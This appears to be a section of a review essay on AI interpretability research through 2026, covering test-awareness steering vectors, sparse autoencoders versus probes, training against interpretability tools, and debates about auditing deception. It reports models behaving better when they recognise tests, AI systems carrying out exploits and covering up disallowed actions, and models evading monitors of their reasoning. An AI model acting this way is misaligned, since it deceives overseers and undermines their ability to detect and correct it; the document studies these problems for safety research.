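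When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 later in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), this was not good news, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a steering vector for this awareness, a direction in the model's internal activity that researchers can add or subtract while the model runs. When the team subtracted the vector, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They needed only one pair of contrasting prompts to find it, and more sophisticated tools gave no better results.

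The 8% is a rough figure. The true rate could be higher, because the subtraction only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being in a test, or lower, because interfering with a model's internals can have side effects that look like misbehaviour. Still, the 0% was no longer credible. The auditors had used the model's internals to make an ordinary behavioural test work again, whereas in 2022 Nanda had imagined reading a model's aims from its internals.

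Anthropic used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in English when it audited Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the tool, which is built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions became more informative during training, although the procedure does not require them to be true or even readable.

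In the audit, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without mentioning it in its text. A language model that writes descriptions can also invent things, so the researchers checked these cases by other methods. They then had AI agents use the tool to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines and could succeed without access to the model's training data. This somewhat supports entry 16, in which AI systems interpret other AI systems.

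### Sparse autoencoders and probes

Much of the field's effort in 2023 and 2024 went into sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They are a response to superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Let x be the list of numbers that makes up a model's internal activity at one point. An SAE rewrites it as

x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

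where c is a constant, each d is a fixed direction and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. Training favours an accurate reconstruction of x in which nearly all the f's are zero. Researchers then look at the texts that make a particular f large and work out what concept it seems to represent. These f's are called latents, or features.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations, so the feature affected behaviour. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, of which 30 million would be at most 3%.

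A linear probe is much simpler. It computes

score = w · x + b,

and researchers fit w and b to labelled examples, so that activity with some property scores high and activity without it scores low. A probe finds only the property that its labels describe, whereas an SAE needs no labels.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included Nanda and Shah, compared SAEs with probes on a practical task, detecting prompts that ask for something harmful. They expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe can use anything in the activation x, including spurious correlations in the training data, while a classifier restricted to a few interpretable SAE latents should have to rely on the concepts that matter.

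The model was Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. The researchers disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. They also made some alarming prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, using types of jailbreak and innocent request that were not in the training set.

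The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC (the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one) of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not even fit the training data. Classifiers that used around 20 latents fit it and also handled new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

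Some of the gap came from information that the SAE lost. When the team trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of on x, performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The team could not tell how much of the rest came from flaws in the SAE. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have done badly.

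The SAEs did help expose a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples included questions. The researchers fixed this before the comparison, so the winning probe had benefited from the SAE too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) showed that simpler methods could find such faults and that, across many datasets, SAEs rarely beat ordinary probes. Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology.

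Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably put too much into SAEs, and moved their own effort elsewhere. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that September that he had become "a big convert to probes". The success of probes bears out Greenblatt's 2023 remark that a probe could catch suspicious internal activity without reverse engineering. Probes help less with deception, because researchers can easily collect and label harmful prompts but not real examples of a capable model deceiving its developers. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

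SAEs remain more useful when nobody knows what to look for, as in microscope AI (15). Amodei wrote that interpretability had begun to help researchers understand the patterns that AI models find in DNA and proteins. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast interview with two people from the interpretability company Goodfire, covers the company's results on predicting Alzheimer's disease. For this to count as microscope AI, people would also have to learn from the model's internals what the predictions are based on and confirm it in patients or in a laboratory. The chess concepts that researchers took from AlphaZero are a clearer case, since skilled players could learn them.

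### Interpretability in the training loop

In 2022 Nanda doubted that a tool would keep giving true readings once developers trained against it, and that doubt has since become something like a rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the same year, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "The Most Forbidden Technique". On this view, developers should train only on a model's outputs, because they need its internals to detect misbehavior.

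In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Steven Byrnes fully accepts this for language models, unless the tools become good enough to detect every bad thought. But Byrnes thinks the human brain does something similar and partly avoids the problem. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. So the brain's reward system must be responding to a belief, which is an internal state.

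Byrnes's explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. In a simplified version,

value of a plan = w · b(plan),

where b is how the brain represents the plan and what would come of it, and w is what the person has learned to want. Prediction errors train b. Reward trains w, and the reward can depend on a reading of b. Since reward never changes b directly, it doesn't push beliefs into a form that the reading would miss. In a language model, by contrast, the training signal changes the same parameters that produce the activity the tool reads.

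This removes the most direct way for training to defeat the tool, but Byrnes described another in a correction added about a week after publishing. If the system already has two deceptive plans and only one sets off the alarm, it may happen to try the other, escape the penalty, and become more likely to use that plan again. It could also learn to evade the alarm gradually, through plans that partly evade it. Byrnes still considers the design worth studying but is not confident that it would work.

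The defence also depends on building an AI with this separation. One reader suggested applying the tool's training signal only to the parameters responsible for a model's desires. But nobody knows whether a language model has such parameters, or whether a model built to have them would perform well enough.

Goodfire wants to use interpretability in training. It argues that developers currently work by guess and check, adjusting the set-up and retraining after each evaluation, and should be able to steer training while it is under way. Its staff have described a proof of concept that uses probes and reinforcement learning to reduce hallucinations. After others criticised the company for this, Nanda defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He did not know whether using such methods on leading models would do more good than harm,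 but thought it a clear mistake not to find out. That is compatible with his position in 2022, since only experiments can show how quickly a tool stops working when it is used in training. The hallucination experiment is relevant because training can favour hallucinations the probe misses, even though the model isn't trying to hide them.

### The argument over how much to understand

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei made the most ambitious case for auditing. He wanted something like a brain scan for AI that would have a high probability of finding deception, power-seeking and other faults, and that developers could repeat after each attempt to fix a model. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei said he would bet strongly on reaching the full version of this scan within five to ten years, but he expected AI equivalent to "a country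 of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, so he saw a race between interpretability and AI capabilities. His main argument was that behaviour is poor evidence when testing for deceit, and he compared relying on it to finding out whether people are terrorists by asking them.

Nanda, who had once believed this argument, answered it in May 2025. He agreed that behavioural tests are unreliable, but thought people were holding interpretability to a lower standard. Interpretability tools also make errors and miss things, he argued, and it is very hard to show that a model contains no deception. He saw no method that would be highly reliable against an AI far more intelligent than people, barring a breakthrough, perhaps by AI researchers. He still thought interpretability would be useful as one safeguard among several, because it might fail in different cases from the others.

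How much an interpretability tool adds to behavioural tests depends on how different the deceptive models it misses are from those the tests miss. In a hypothetical case where the tests miss 20% of deceptive models and the tool misses 50%, the two together miss 10% if their misses are independent. If the tool misses every model that the tests miss, the combined rate stays at 20% and the tool adds nothing. Even a 10% miss rate is far from the 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe that Nanda suggested as a standard for high reliability.

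That December, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned this attitude into a research programme. The team recommended starting from a real problem, choosing a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes or reading the model's written reasoning. It advised researchers driven by curiosity to explore for a fixed period (the team uses two weeks) and then find a task that tests what they think they have learned.

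The team's best evidence was its own experience. The team had spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct a model's activity more accurately, without knowing how accurate the reconstructions had to be or how much a given improvement helped. It learned far more from comparisons like the one on harmful prompts. The Sonnet 4.5 audit showed that people could do something important with a very incomplete understanding of a model.

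Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compared pragmatic methods to debugging a program by having it print messages, which gives a few clues at a time and can mislead, whereas a real debugger can reveal at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Gao also argued that understanding should stay useful for longer, because future AI will probably be very different from current models, and people who know why an alignment method works can better tell when it will stop working.

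Gao disputed the idea that ambitious work has no way to measure progress. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest replacement tests, of the kind Greenblatt and Shlegeris had discussed, so there is plenty of room to improve, and there had been progress on easier tests. The "John" and "Mary" circuit that Segerie had criticised had more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's group could now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it had done so by training new, small models to be readable, rather than explaining an existing one. Gao accepted that this approach could not scale to leading models, but hoped to get from an interpretable GPT-1 to an interpretable GPT-2 by learning from each step.

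In the comments, a critic asked what full understanding would mean, since AI models contain more detail about the world than anyone could hold in mind. The critic argued that answering one question at a time does not avoid the problem, because being certain of an answer requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would make it wrong. And if good but imperfect explanations are enough, the ambitious programme starts to look like the pragmatic one. Another commenter replied that the pragmatic approach is limited because the more developers act on a signal, the more they encourage models that evade it, whereas deeper understanding would let them correct the underlying cause.

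Both the critic and Nanda's team wanted ambitious work to continue, though the team wanted to judge it by what people could do with it. Their disagreement is largely about time. A method that needs ten years and a lot of AI labour is a reasonable bet for someone who expects to have both, but much less attractive to a team that sees a substantial chance of AGI arriving in two to five years.

### How readable single neurons are

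The case against full understanding weakened in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had misled the field. Cammarata had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure.

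Cammarata's explanation is that neurons come to detect things related to what they already detect. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the network had combined unrelated things at random. The 90% figure is loose, as Cammarata admits, because it depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one regards as a single function.

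Anthropic's evidence came the next month and used a different measure. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. The connection is in its output, since it adds "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

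A network can be hard to understand even when its individual neurons are readable, if too many of them matter at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of a Qwen model active for each token, or piece of text, and the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same level. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

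Even a 2.9% rise in loss may be too much for an audit. It would take a loss of 2.00 to about 2.06, and that difference is the whole gap between the old and new models in Greenblatt's 2023 argument. Segerie's objection also still holds, because a list of harmless neurons does not show what they do together. Bushnaq's argument that researchers should stop treating neurons as the basic units now looks weaker.

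In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAEs had done against probes. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. By comparing each neuron before and after extra training, an auditor could also find behaviours that the training had hidden in a model. The same approach suggested that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge hid it instead.

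### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly pursued full understanding of a network's mechanisms. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason was that the team had real misbehaviour to explain. Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To find the cause, investigators often need to know what a model was representing internally when it acted, which may not be clear from its outputs. This applies Nanda's entry 1, the force-multiplier, to incidents instead of experiments.

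The other main reason concerns reading a model's written reasoning, the alternative that Segerie preferred in 2023 and Nanda ranked ahead of interpretability in 2025. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concluded that the need for tools that inspect internal activity directly had become more urgent.
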